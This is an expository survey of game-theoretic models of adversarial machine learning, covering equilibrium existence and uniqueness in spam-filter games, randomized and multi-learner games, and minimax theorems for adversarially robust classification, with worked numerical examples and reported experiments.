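The proof uses the pseudo-Jacobian J, the matrix of the pseudo-gradient's derivatives, to check Rosen's condition that the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone. The condition holds and the equilibrium is unique if J is positive definite at every pair of choices, meaning that u·Ju is positive for every nonzero vector u.

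1. **Divide the manipulator into n players.** Each one controls a single message, and all of them have the manipulator's original cost function. Because that cost is convex and the messages can vary independently, the game with n + 1 players has the same equilibria as the game with two. Rosen's condition allows a separate positive weight for each player's gradient, so the division yields n + 1 weights to choose instead of two. Brückner and colleagues give the learner weight 1 and the player with message i weight aᵢ/bᵢ.

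2. **Split J into three matrices.** One collects the second derivatives of the losses. Another has the regularisers' minimum curvature on its diagonal and the first derivatives of the losses off it. The last holds whatever curvature the regularisers have beyond the minimum. If none of the three ever gives a negative u·Ju and one always gives a positive value, their sum is positive definite.

3. **Match the curvatures of the two losses.** Suppose that a change u shifts the score of message i by p through the learner's weights and by q through the message itself. In the matrix of second derivatives, message i then contributes aᵢ(p + q)(ℓ_L″p + ℓ_M″q). If ℓ_L″ and ℓ_M″ are equal, this is aᵢℓ″(p + q)², which is never negative. If they differ, some p and q make it negative. The logistic losses pass because log(1 + e^z) and log(1 + e^(−z)) differ by exactly z, and a straight line has no curvature.

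4. **Bound the slopes.** The matrix with first derivatives is positive definite if the regularisers are strong enough to outweigh them. Let m_L and m_M be the minimum curvatures of Ω_L and Ω_M, and let τ be the largest possible value of half of |ℓ_L′ + ℓ_M′|. It is enough that

   ρ_L·ρ_M > τ² (Σ aᵢbᵢ)/(m_L m_M).

5. **Check the leftover curvature.** This matrix causes no trouble if the two players weight every message equally, or if the cost of changing one message doesn't depend on what happens to the others. The squared distance in Nash logistic regression meets the latter condition.

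Equal curvature is the restrictive assumption here, and Brückner and colleagues call it crucial. The filter and the senders can still have different goals, because aᵢ and bᵢ can be any positive numbers.

### What the bound says about a growing budget

In the unweighted logistic case all aᵢ and bᵢ equal 1/n, so Σ aᵢbᵢ is 1/n. The minimum curvatures are 1 for the learner and 1/n for the manipulator, and τ is below 1. The factors of n cancel, and a unique equilibrium is certain if

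ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_M.

If ρ_M falls from 8 to 2, the smallest ρ_L that guarantees uniqueness rises from 0.125 to 0.5. The learner sets ρ_L, so it can always guarantee uniqueness, but a heavier penalty shrinks the weights and makes the filter worse at telling spam from other mail. The condition has the same form as κ < 1 in the θ and s game, where the learner's own curvature is 1, the manipulator's is 1/κ, and their product must exceed the squared effect of one player on the other.

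The value of τ comes from legitimate mail, where the slopes of the two losses are identical and half their sum can approach 1. On spam, the slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel, so half their sum is at most 1/2 in size. Legitimate mail, on which the players agree, is therefore the greater threat to the uniqueness of the equilibrium.

The game can have several equilibria when both players benefit from the same outcome, as an example with one legitimate message shows. The message has a single feature, originally zero. The learner chooses the feature's weight w, and the manipulator changes its value to v. Both players have the loss log(1 + e^(wv)), to which the learner adds the penalty ρ_L w²/2 and the manipulator adds ρ_M v²/2. The loss is lower when w and v have opposite signs, and it doesn't matter which is negative. If ρ_L·ρ_M is at least 1/4, the only equilibrium is w = v = 0. If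 the product is smaller, there are three. When ρ_L = ρ_M = 1/4, they are (0, 0), (1.05, −1.05) and (−1.05, 1.05). Each player's loss plus penalty is 0.43 at either nonzero equilibrium, but 1.52 if the players follow different ones and both choose 1.05.

In this example, the equilibrium stays unique until the product ρ_L·ρ_M falls to a quarter of the bound that guarantees uniqueness. The general bound is also loose for ordinary samples because it is derived as if every message were legitimate. If half the sample is spam, the same proof guarantees uniqueness when ρ_L·ρ_M ≥ 0.625.

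Brückner and colleagues also define a Nash support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero for messages well on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the rest, so only some of the training messages determine the filter. The hinge loss has no second derivative at the kink where it starts to rise, so Brückner and colleagues replace the kink with a piece of a cosine curve. They obtain the same bound, but with > in place of ≥.

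### The error in the 2009 theorem

In an earlier paper, *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) stated conditions under which these games have a unique equilibrium and used them to derive algorithms. Kanzow later found a flaw in their proof. They had split the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices, shown that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum.

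That inference is invalid for non-symmetric matrices, and the pseudo-Jacobian of a general-sum game usually isn't symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2. Rosen's condition also requires a positive definite matrix, and positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that when the matrix isn't symmetric. The first matrix above, for instance, gives u·Ju = −2 for u = (1, −1).

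The 2012 proof avoids both problems by working with u·Ju directly. This quantity is additive in J, so it is positive if J is the sum of two matrices that never give a negative value and a third that always gives a positive one. The equal-curvature condition and the bound on ρ_L·ρ_M ensure that the three matrices meet these requirements.

### Does play reach one equilibrium in practice?

Brückner and colleagues tested the game on four collections of emails with known dates. The largest holds 169,612 messages from an email provider, sent between 2007 and 2010. The others are a mailing-list archive with added spam (128,117 messages), the researchers' own mail (108,178) and a public benchmark, TREC 2007 (75,496), which covers only about three months.

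To look for multiple equilibria, they drew 400 messages, ran two algorithms from random starting points, and measured the distance between the resulting filters. They repeated this ten times for each setting of the two parameters. One algorithm minimises the sum of how much each player could reduce its loss by changing only its own strategy, which is zero only at an equilibrium. The other takes a trial step along the players' gradients, computes the gradients at the new point, and uses these new gradients to take the real step from the original point.

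All runs ended at the same filter, to within numerical accuracy, when the bound held and also when ρ_L·ρ_M was too small by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these larger violations as factors of 8 and 16, but the plot's legend lists 16 and 64. Either way, the bound is conservative on real mail. The single-message example also breaks down just beyond a factor of 4, though the match may be a coincidence.

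### The price of preparing for a manipulator

The next experiment compared Nash filters with ordinary ones. The learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The manipulator had its own sample of the same size, which it either left alone or altered according to the equilibrium. The table gives the average F-measure for logistic regression over 100 repetitions. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

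| Corpus | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter protects against manipulation but scores lower when there is none, and on two of the corpora this loss is large. On the provider's mail, it scores 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter if senders do nothing and 0.013 higher if they play the equilibrium. By simple averaging, it is the better choice only if the chance of manipulation is above about 72%. This threshold is 65% for the private mail and 14% for the other two corpora. The Nash support vector machine shows a similar pattern with a smaller loss. On the provider's mail,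 it scores 0.939 with or without manipulation, while the ordinary version scores 0.955 without manipulation and 0.928 with it.

This comparison favours the Nash filter in one respect, because the altered mail comes from the game the filter was built for. Brückner and colleagues say they can't be certain that real spam senders play an equilibrium, so they also trained filters on old mail and tested them on real later mail. They split each corpus's test period into 20 consecutive parts, which gave 80 comparisons overall. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of these and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 and significantly worse in 2.

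The comparison also included a zero-sum method, a support vector machine trained for the worst case in which the manipulator deletes up to 25 words from every spam message. It lost to Nash logistic regression by 57 to 5 and even to the ordinary support vector machine by 30 to 20. These results fit the claim that zero-sum models are too pessimistic for spam, but they aren't a clean test of it, because the zero-sum manipulator can only delete words, whereas the Nash manipulator can also add them.

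On TREC 2007 all the methods performed similarly, probably because mail hardly changes over the three months it covers. The gains on other datasets show that Nash filters cope better with mail that changes over time, but they don't show that senders caused the change by responding to filters. Their advantage was largest with small and medium training samples. One of the algorithms took up to 150 times as long to train as the corresponding ordinary filter.

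### How much the mail changes, and a parameter nobody can measure

At equilibrium, the manipulator adds and deletes more words as ρ_M falls. In the provider's corpus, under Nash logistic regression, it adds 22.5 words to the average spam message and deletes 31.2. In the mailing-list corpus, the figures are 8.6 and 10.9. Legitimate messages hardly change, with about one word or less added and deleted on average, even though the game lets the manipulator alter them just as easily. This makes sense because a message with a strongly negative score already gets through, so changing it would gain the sender almost nothing.

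The learner needs ρ_M to compute any of this. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on the 2,000 oldest messages of each corpus and checking performance on the next 2,000. ρ_M made almost no difference to the F-measure on the second 2,000, although it had a much stronger effect on the later test mail. The learner's parameter ρ_L was easier to estimate this way once ρ_M was fixed. They set ρ_M to 8 for Nash logistic regression and to 2 for the support vector machine because these values had generally done best on the second 2,000.

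The equilibrium model has a serious weakness because the manipulator's budget determines both the equilibrium filter and the ρ_L that guarantees uniqueness, but the learner can see the budget's effect only after the mail has changed.

### Filters and messages with random variation

Spam senders often insert random text, and a filter with some randomness is harder to reverse-engineer. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) therefore lets each player choose the parameters of a probability distribution. The filter and the messages are then drawn at random from these distributions. In the paper's main example, the distributions are normal and each player picks the means and standard deviations. This gives the players fewer options than mixed strategies would, so Glicksberg's theorem doesn't settle whether an equilibrium exists.

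Their existence theorem applies the one by Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg to expected costs, which must be continuous in all the parameters and quasiconvex (the counterpart of quasiconcave payoffs) in the player's own. For uniqueness they again use Rosen's condition, and their bound is

(ρ_L m_L + k_L)(ρ_M m_M + k_M) > T.

Here m_L and m_M are the minimum curvatures of the expected regularisers, and k_L and k_M are those of the expected losses, each taken in the player's own parameters. T measures how strongly the players affect each other's gradients. It is the largest eigenvalue of RRᵀ over all parameters, where R is the average of the two matrices of cross-derivatives.

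Their support vector machine meets the conditions of the existence theorem but not those of the uniqueness theorem. Its score contains a constant term b, which shifts the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. The learner's regulariser does not penalise b, so it is flat in that direction and m_L is zero. Setting b to zero or adding a small penalty on b² would meet the uniqueness conditions for suitable ρ_L and ρ_M.

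Rota Bulò and colleagues chose not to enforce the bound. They argue that meeting it means raising ρ_L or ρ_M, and that either can make the filter worse. A higher ρ_L restricts the filter, while a higher ρ_M means that the learner trains against a manipulator weaker than the real one. Their argument is reasonable, given that the static game's algorithms kept finding a single equilibrium well outside the guaranteed range. However, a learner who ignores the bound has no protection if several equilibria exist and the manipulator aims for a different one.

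The players randomise only because the rules require it. The losses are convex, so spreading a player's choice around its mean can only raise that player's expected loss, and the regularisers also penalise the spread. Each player therefore picks the smallest variance the rules permit, which in the experiments was 0.001 for the messages and 0.000001 for the filter's weights.

In the experiments, the manipulator knew the filter and moved each input as far as a fixed limit allowed in the direction that most lowered the input's score, rather than playing the equilibrium. On handwritten digits, with false alarms held at 1%, the randomised filter was about as robust as the Nash support vector machine at telling 1 from 3. At telling 6 from 7, it matched the worst-case support vector machine, and both were more robust than the Nash version. A worst-case model is a reasonable choice if the manipulator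 does as much damage as it can.

### Several learners and one attack

Spam templates and malware usually go out to many organisations at once. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, study n learners who each fit a linear regression to the same data X and y. They choose their coefficient vectors θ₁ to θₙ simultaneously. The manipulator sees these and then produces one altered data set X′ to use against all of them, so the equilibrium is Nash among the learners and Stackelberg between them and the manipulator. The manipulator wants every prediction to land near a target z, and its cost is

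Σ ‖X′θᵢ − z‖² + λ‖X′ − X‖².

The parameter λ plays the role of ρ_M, and a smaller λ corresponds to a larger budget. Each test case is altered with probability β, and a learner's cost is its expected squared error.

The manipulator's best response has an explicit formula, but it contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's coefficients. Substituting it into the learners' costs gives functions that are too complicated to analyse. Tong and colleagues therefore remove the learners from the inverse one at a time and bound what is left at each step. The result is an upper bound on learner i's cost:

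‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + (β/λ²) ‖z − y‖² Σⱼ (θⱼ·θᵢ)² + a constant.

They drop the constant, which has no effect on anyone's best choice, and treat the rest as the cost in a new game. Its pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite if the columns of X are linearly independent, so the new game has a unique equilibrium, at which all learners choose the same θ. Each learner can find it alone by minimising

‖Xθ − y‖² + (β(n + 1)/(2λ²)) ‖z − y‖² (θ·θ)².

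The manipulator's cost acts as a penalty on large coefficients. Halving λ quadruples the penalty, which pushes the coefficients towards zero. Adding learners has a similar effect, and with five learners the penalty is three times what a single learner would use.

The equilibrium is unique only in the approximate game. The bound by itself doesn't show that the two games have similar equilibria, because the coefficients lie in a bounded set, so a large enough constant would turn almost any formula into an upper bound. The smallest possible case is easy to solve exactly. It has one learner, one data point with x = 1 and y = 1, a target of z = 2, and β = 1. If the learner can choose any θ between −20 and 20, the equilibria are as follows.

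| λ | θ in the original game | θ in the approximate game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 and −10.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.62 and −1.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 and −0.37 | 0.16 |

The original game has two equilibria, and in both the learner predicts the altered point perfectly. The approximation finds a solution near the positive equilibrium. It adjusts the coefficient too little for a small budget and too much for a large one, but it correctly shrinks the coefficient as tampering becomes easier.

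Tong and colleagues tested the approximate equilibrium with five learners on wine ratings, Boston house prices and malicious PDF files. The manipulator gave its best response to the fitted models. The equilibrium models had clearly lower errors than ordinary regression and two standard regularised versions, except in some cases without manipulation. They mostly kept this advantage when the learners had wrong values for λ, β and z. Overestimating the manipulator's strength did less harm than underestimating it, so a learner who can't measure the manipulator's budget does better to assume a large one.

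## Inputs shifted within a fixed radius: when an equilibrium exists

A learner that doesn't know what a manipulator wants can prepare for one that does as much damage as possible. Much of the research on image classifiers takes this approach, because changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. For each test input x with true label y, the manipulator can replace x with any x′ within distance ε of x, but it can't change y. The learner's loss is the share of altered inputs that its classifier gets wrong. The manipulator gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

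The main theorems about this game reach different conclusions because they assume different sets of classifiers for the learner and different costs for the manipulator. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that the game has no pure equilibrium. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that it has a mixed one, at least approximately. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) finds a pure equilibrium. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extends that work to surrogate losses, which are easier to minimise than a count of errors.

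| Source | What the learner may choose | Manipulator's cost within the radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | One classifier, given by the sign of a continuous function | A penalty for moving inputs | No pure equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | A mixture over any family of classifiers | None | Strong duality, with an exact or approximate mixed equilibrium |
| Pydi and Jog | Any measurable region to label positive | None | Pure equilibrium for two classes |
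| Frank and Niles-Weed | Any measurable score function, with a surrogate loss | None | Strong duality for two classes, with an optimal choice for each player |

### Who moves first

Let R(h, Q) be the error of classifier h on data with distribution Q, and let 𝒜 be the set of distributions that the manipulator can produce by moving no input further than ε. The two orders of play are

learner first: min over h of max over Q in 𝒜 of R(h, Q)

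manipulator first: max over Q in 𝒜 of min over h of R(h, Q)

The player who moves second can adapt to the other's move, so the manipulator-first number is never larger than the learner-first number. This inequality, called weak duality, holds in every zero-sum game. Strong duality means that the two numbers are equal, so the order of play doesn't matter.

A distribution Q may split an input, sending half of its probability to one place and half to another, so 𝒜 already includes the manipulator's randomised attacks. Meunier and colleagues show that when the manipulator can see the classifier, some best attack sends each input to a single place, even if the classifier is a mixture, so splitting helps only a manipulator who has to move first.

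An example with one input shows that the learner's options matter more. Suppose the learner has m classifiers, and the ball of radius ε around the input contains m separate regions. Classifier i is wrong in region i and right everywhere else in the ball.

- If the learner commits to one classifier, the manipulator moves the input into that classifier's region, and the error is 1.
- If the learner picks a classifier at random with equal probabilities, every point in the ball fools at most one of them. This is the attribute game with one corrupted copy out of m, so the error at equilibrium is 1/m.
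- If the learner can use any measurable rule, it gives the whole ball the correct label, and the error is 0.

With ten classifiers, the learner-first error is therefore 1, 0.1 or 0, depending on what the learner may choose. Mixing helps less when the regions overlap. If k of the m classifiers are wrong at the same point, the uniform mixture fails there with probability k/m, and if all of them are wrong there, mixing does not help. This matters in practice because an attack designed for one network often fools another trained for the same task.

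A perfect rule is usually impossible when the data contain both classes, because the balls around positive and negative inputs may overlap. In an example from Meunier and colleagues, the radius is 1, half of the data are negative inputs at 0, and the rest are positive inputs split equally between −1 and 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that labels everything below −1/2 positive and one that labels everything above 1/2 positive. The manipulator can make either of them wrong on every input. If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the error falls to 3/4, because the manipulator has to guess which way to push the negative inputs. At equilibrium, the manipulator also tosses a coin to choose that direction.

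However, a classifier that labels everything negative has an error of 1/2, whatever the manipulator does. No classifier can guarantee a lower error, since the manipulator can move all the inputs, half of them positive and half negative, to 0. The coin toss therefore helps only when the classifiers are poorly chosen.

### Why a mixed equilibrium exists

Meunier and colleagues describe the manipulator's budget with the infinite-Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other in this distance if one can turn into the other without any probability mass moving further than ε. The Wasserstein budget in the signal-estimation game limited only the average movement. Their proof of strong duality has four steps:

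1. The set 𝒜 is convex. A manipulator who can produce Q₁ and Q₂ can also produce an equal blend, by sending half of each input's mass according to each plan.
2. The set 𝒜 is compact. Some bounded region contains nearly all the original data, so the same region widened by ε contains nearly all the altered data, and no mass can escape to infinity as it could in Huber's game. A limit of moves no longer than ε is also no longer than ε, so 𝒜 contains its limits.
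3. The expected loss is linear in Q and linear in the learner's probabilities.
4. Fan's minimax theorem then makes the two orders of play equal. It requires compactness for only one of the players, so the learner's family of classifiers can be as large as all neural networks of some design.

The loss must be bounded, and it must not drop suddenly when a sequence of inputs reaches its limit. Counting a score of exactly zero as an error satisfies this condition if the score is continuous. This rule also avoids the problem of the sender who had no best response because they wanted the highest score below a filter's threshold.

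The theorem guarantees an optimal strategy for the manipulator, but not for the learner. If the learner has finitely many classifiers, an optimal mixture exists and the equilibrium is exact. For an infinite family, Meunier and colleagues require a compact set of parameters and a loss that doesn't jump up in the limit as the parameters change. A count of errors can violate the second condition, because a score may shrink towards zero while the classification stays correct, then count as an error when it reaches zero. The learner can then get within any chosen δ > 0 of the value, but might not reach it.

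### When one classifier is enough

Pydi and Jog let the learner label any measurable region positive and find a pure equilibrium. They relate the game to Huber's test between two contaminated hypotheses, but limit the manipulator by a radius instead of a contamination share. The manipulator moves each class within this radius to make the two distributions as hard as possible to tell apart. The value of the game is the resulting Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve on those distributions.

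Their main tool is a generalisation of Strassen's theorem from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. When the two classes are equally common, the argument is short:

1. If a positive and a negative input are at most 2ε apart, the manipulator can move both to the midpoint, and any classifier then gets one of them wrong. Let D be the share of each class that remains when the manipulator has paired up as much of the data as it can. The learner's error is at least (1 − D)/2.
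2. By Strassen's theorem, some set S accounts for the failure to pair up the rest. The share of positive inputs in S exceeds the share of negative inputs within 2ε of S by exactly D.
3. The learner labels every point within ε of S positive. A positive input from S can't leave this region, and a negative input more than 2ε from S can't enter it. The error is therefore at most (1 − D)/2.

The two bounds agree, so the pairing and the region form an equilibrium. The learner doesn't need to randomize, because it can redraw the region's boundary anywhere. Step 1 relies on midpoints, so Pydi and Jog prove the result for Euclidean space and other spaces with a midpoint property. They also had to repair the definition of the error, because widening a set by ε can produce a set whose probability the usual theory doesn't define. Some earlier proofs had ignored this.

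For example, suppose positive inputs are normally distributed with mean 1 and negative inputs with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.5. The manipulator moves every input by 0.5 towards the other class, and the learner's best threshold remains at zero. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. The manipulation raises the error from 0.159 to 0.309.

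### How a small cost removes the pure equilibrium

Pinot and colleagues acknowledge this kind of equilibrium but call it trivial, because the manipulator moves even inputs whose classification it can't change. They therefore subtract a penalty from the manipulator's gain, equal to λ (between 0 and 1) times either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them. They also assume that inputs of both classes can occur everywhere.

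If the manipulator is penalized for the share of inputs it moves, it responds to the threshold at zero by moving only the inputs that it can push across. These are the positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 and the negative inputs between −0.5 and 0, or 15% of each class. The strip just above zero then contains only negative inputs, and the strip just below it only positive ones. If the learner reverses its labels in both strips, its error on these data falls from 0.309 to 0.067, so the threshold is no longer a best response. The reversed classifier isn't stable either, and its error rises to 0.5 once the manipulator responds to it.

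The general proof follows the same reasoning. A manipulator who is penalized for every move does not move inputs that are already misclassified. It does move all the correctly classified inputs out of a strip on at least one side of the boundary. Only misclassified inputs remain in that strip, so the learner gains by relabeling it.

The proof assumes that the classifier has a boundary, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee one. If positive inputs are more common than negative ones at every point, the learner can label everything positive. The manipulator then can't change any result and has no reason to move anything, so a pure equilibrium exists despite the penalty.

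In the example with two normal distributions, the penalty removes the exact equilibrium but barely changes the value when λ is small. If the learner moves first and uses the threshold at zero, its loss net of the penalty is 0.309 − 0.15λ. If the manipulator moves first, it can shift every input by 0.5 and guarantee a value of at least 0.309 − λ. The order of play therefore changes the value by at most 0.85λ, which is less than 0.01 when λ is 0.01.

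Pinot and colleagues conclude that mixing classifiers always helps the learner, but this fails in the exceptional case where labelling everything positive is an equilibrium. Their mixture uses the original classifier with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ, and otherwise uses a second classifier that reverses the labels in a strip beside the boundary. In the same example, reversing one strip lowers the learner's net loss by 0.12 times the second classifier's probability. That probability must be below λ, so the guaranteed gain is tiny when the penalty is small.

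A cost of moving also matters in other games. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision, and identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier outperforms the best deterministic one. It also notes that existing regulations may limit randomised decisions in some areas.

### What surrogate losses change

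Minimising the number of errors on a training set is computationally intractable in general, so learners minimise a surrogate loss instead. The classifier gives each input a score f(x), and the margin is how far that score lies on the correct side of zero. Frank and Niles-Weed cover any surrogate that is non-negative, never increases with the margin, tends to zero as the margin grows, and satisfies a mild continuity condition. They prove strong duality and show that both players have optimal strategies, as long as the learner's scores may be infinite.

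They also prove a complementary slackness theorem, which links the two players' optimal choices. The theorem implies that certain attacks are as strong as possible against every function that minimises the surrogate loss. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain why attacks transfer between networks, since the best attack then depends on the data and not on a particular model. Pinot and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that an attack designed for all classifiers is always weaker than one tailored to a single classifier. Their manipulator incurs a penalty, though, and in the normal example the advantage of tailoring is at most 0.85λ.

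Strong duality for a surrogate loss doesn't ensure that minimising that loss also minimises errors. Suppose all the data are at one point, half positive and half negative, and the learner uses the logistic loss. A score of zero throughout the ball gives the lowest possible loss, 0.693. A classifier that scores 0.01 in part of the ball and −0.01 in the rest has a loss of 0.698 under attack. Yet the manipulator can make it wrong on every input, while a constant label is wrong on only half. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum but the error rate stays at 1.

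Frank and Niles-Weed report that a family of surrogates used in applications is inconsistent in this sense. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) applies the minimax theorems for errors and for surrogates to this problem. Meunier and colleagues also show that one classifier is enough for strong duality if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. The same difficulty limits this result because, as they point out, no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count when a manipulator is present.

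### More than two classes

The pairing argument doesn't extend to three classes, and a learner with access to every measurable rule may need a mixed strategy. For example, suppose three equally common classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and ε is 0.55. The manipulator can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, but it can't move all three to the centre, which is 0.577 from each corner.

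A single classifier protects a class only if it labels the whole ball around that class's corner correctly. Any two of these balls overlap, so the classifier can protect at most one class, and its error is at least 2/3. If the learner instead tosses a coin between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap, the error is 1/2. The manipulator can force an error of at least 1/2 by moving half of each class to each of its two nearest midpoints. Strong duality therefore holds with mixing and fails without it. Meunier and colleagues prove that it holds with mixing for any number of classes.

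*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) addresses how low a learner's loss can be when there are more than two classes and the loss isn't simply a count of errors.

### Computing the mixture

If the learner has a fixed list of classifiers and each input has a finite list of possible moves, the game reduces to a linear program. The learner chooses a probability for each classifier and a number tᵢ for each input i. It minimises the average of the tᵢ, under the constraint that each tᵢ is at least the mixture's error at every possible move of input i. The dual of this program gives the manipulator's optimal probabilities.

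In an even smaller table, the manipulator chooses among whole attack methods. Suppose attack A fools network 1 on 90% of inputs and network 2 on 30%, while attack B fools them on 20% and 80%. The learner's best mixture uses network 1 with probability 5/12 and has a worst-case error of 55%, compared with 80% for the better single network. If the manipulator finds another attack that fools each network on 60% of inputs, the error at equilibrium, called the value of the game, rises to 60%. Omitting attacks from the table can therefore make the computed value too low, while omitting classifiers can make it too high. If both lists are incomplete, the computed value may be too high or too low, so it can't serve as an upper or lower bound.

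Meunier and colleagues offer two algorithms for L fixed classifiers that don't need a complete list of moves. The first starts with equal probabilities. In each round it finds a near-optimal attack on the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss on the attacked data, and shifts probability away from the classifiers with high losses. After T rounds, the best mixture so far is within

2δ + 2M√L/√T

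of the optimum, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in the attack step. With ten classifiers and M = 1, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes 400,000 rounds. The attack step is also hard, because finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even when all the classifiers are linear.

The other algorithm samples random points in each ball and replaces the worst loss with a smoothed maximum. This makes the problem smooth and convex, so standard methods solve it quickly. Less smoothing brings the problem closer to the true game but requires many more samples. The bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/τ), where τ is the amount of smoothing. This factor is about 22,000 when M = 1 and τ = 0.1.

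They tried both algorithms on 1,000 artificial points in the plane with ten random linear classifiers. Negative points came from a cluster in the middle and positive points from clusters on either side, much like the three-point example. The best mixture had a lower error than the best single classifier only when the radius exceeded 2.

### Tests on images

Pinot and colleagues tested mixing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and then another on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. The test attack took repeated gradient steps against the whole mixture and could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Under this attack, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network and zero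 for an ordinary one. On unaltered images, their accuracies were 0.80, 0.83 and 0.88 respectively.

Mixing accounts for only about 0.09 or 0.10 of the 0.13 gain. The mixture's first network had been selected for its resistance to attack and scored 0.46 alone. When Pinot and colleagues instead built the mixture from the network that scored 0.42, it reached 0.52. Their theorem about penalties doesn't explain the gain, because this attack had no penalty for moving an image within the radius. A more likely explanation is that training finds networks from a limited set, as in the examples where the learner had only a few classifiers.

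Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in 2021, with a different network design and a stronger final test. They trained up to four networks together, alternately updating the networks and their probabilities. Mixtures outperformed a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and they thought it was hard to draw precise conclusions from so few runs.

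All these accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. The choice of attack can also change which mixture looks most robust. In a further run with five networks, the mixture at the end of training, after 198 passes through the data, looked most robust under a 20-step attack. Under a stronger 100-step attack, its accuracy was 45.3%, while an earlier version from pass 101 reached 47.6%.

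## How the robust classifier changes as the radius grows

For each radius ε, if there are two classes and the manipulator can move inputs without penalty within that radius, some single classifier has the lowest worst-case error. Researchers call it an adversarial Bayes classifier. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary Bayes classifier, which gives each point the label that is more probable there. Increasing the radius can't lower the worst-case error, but it doesn't always change the classifier.

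In the earlier example of two normal classes with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, the cut at zero stays optimal for every ε up to 1. Its error under attack, which is the value of the game, is Φ(ε − 1). This rises from 0.159 at ε = 0 to 0.5 at ε = 1, where the two altered classes are identical.

Beyond ε = 1, the robust classifier changes but the value stays at 0.5, because a learner who gives every input the same label is wrong on only half of them. The cut at zero now has a higher error (0.69 at ε = 1.5), so the learner has to abandon it.

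### The value as a number of pairs

Pydi and Jog found their equilibrium by pairing inputs from opposite classes. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already used such pairs to compute the value from a finite data set:

1. Draw a line between a positive and a negative point whenever they are at most 2ε apart.
2. Choose as many lines as possible without using any point twice. As before, the learner gets at least one point of each chosen pair wrong.
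3. The lowest worst-case error is the number of pairs divided by the number of points.

The learner can achieve this error by picking one point from each pair so that the picked points touch every line, including the lines left out in step 2. The König–Egerváry theorem on matchings guarantees that such a choice exists. The learner accepts errors on the picked points. Any two remaining points of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart, so the learner can label the whole ball around each of them correctly.

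For example, take a positive point at 0 and negative points at −1 and 1. Once ε reaches 0.5, the positive point is within reach of both negative points but can pair with only one, so the value is 1/3. The learner achieves this by labelling everything negative. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the formula for equally common classes, and *Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) extended it to classes of unequal size.

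For normal classes with the same covariance, even in many dimensions, the manipulator's best pairing is to shift each class by a constant vector and pair the points that then coincide. If the manipulator's distance is measured the same way as the spread of the data, the same classifier stays optimal as the radius grows, until the classes become identical. Otherwise the optimal decision boundary can rotate as the radius grows.

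Suppose the class means are (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), each feature has standard deviation 1, and the manipulator can change each feature by up to ε. The learner's best weights are proportional to the first class mean with each entry reduced by ε, to a minimum of zero. They are (1, 0.3) at ε = 0, (0.8, 0.1) at ε = 0.2 and (0.7, 0) at ε = 0.3, where the learner stops using the second feature. The value of the game rises from 0.148 to 0.242 over this range.

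Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the matching on 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared the value with the error of a network trained on attacked images. The network's error was higher than the value, and the gap widened with the radius. Training stopped converging at a Euclidean radius of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

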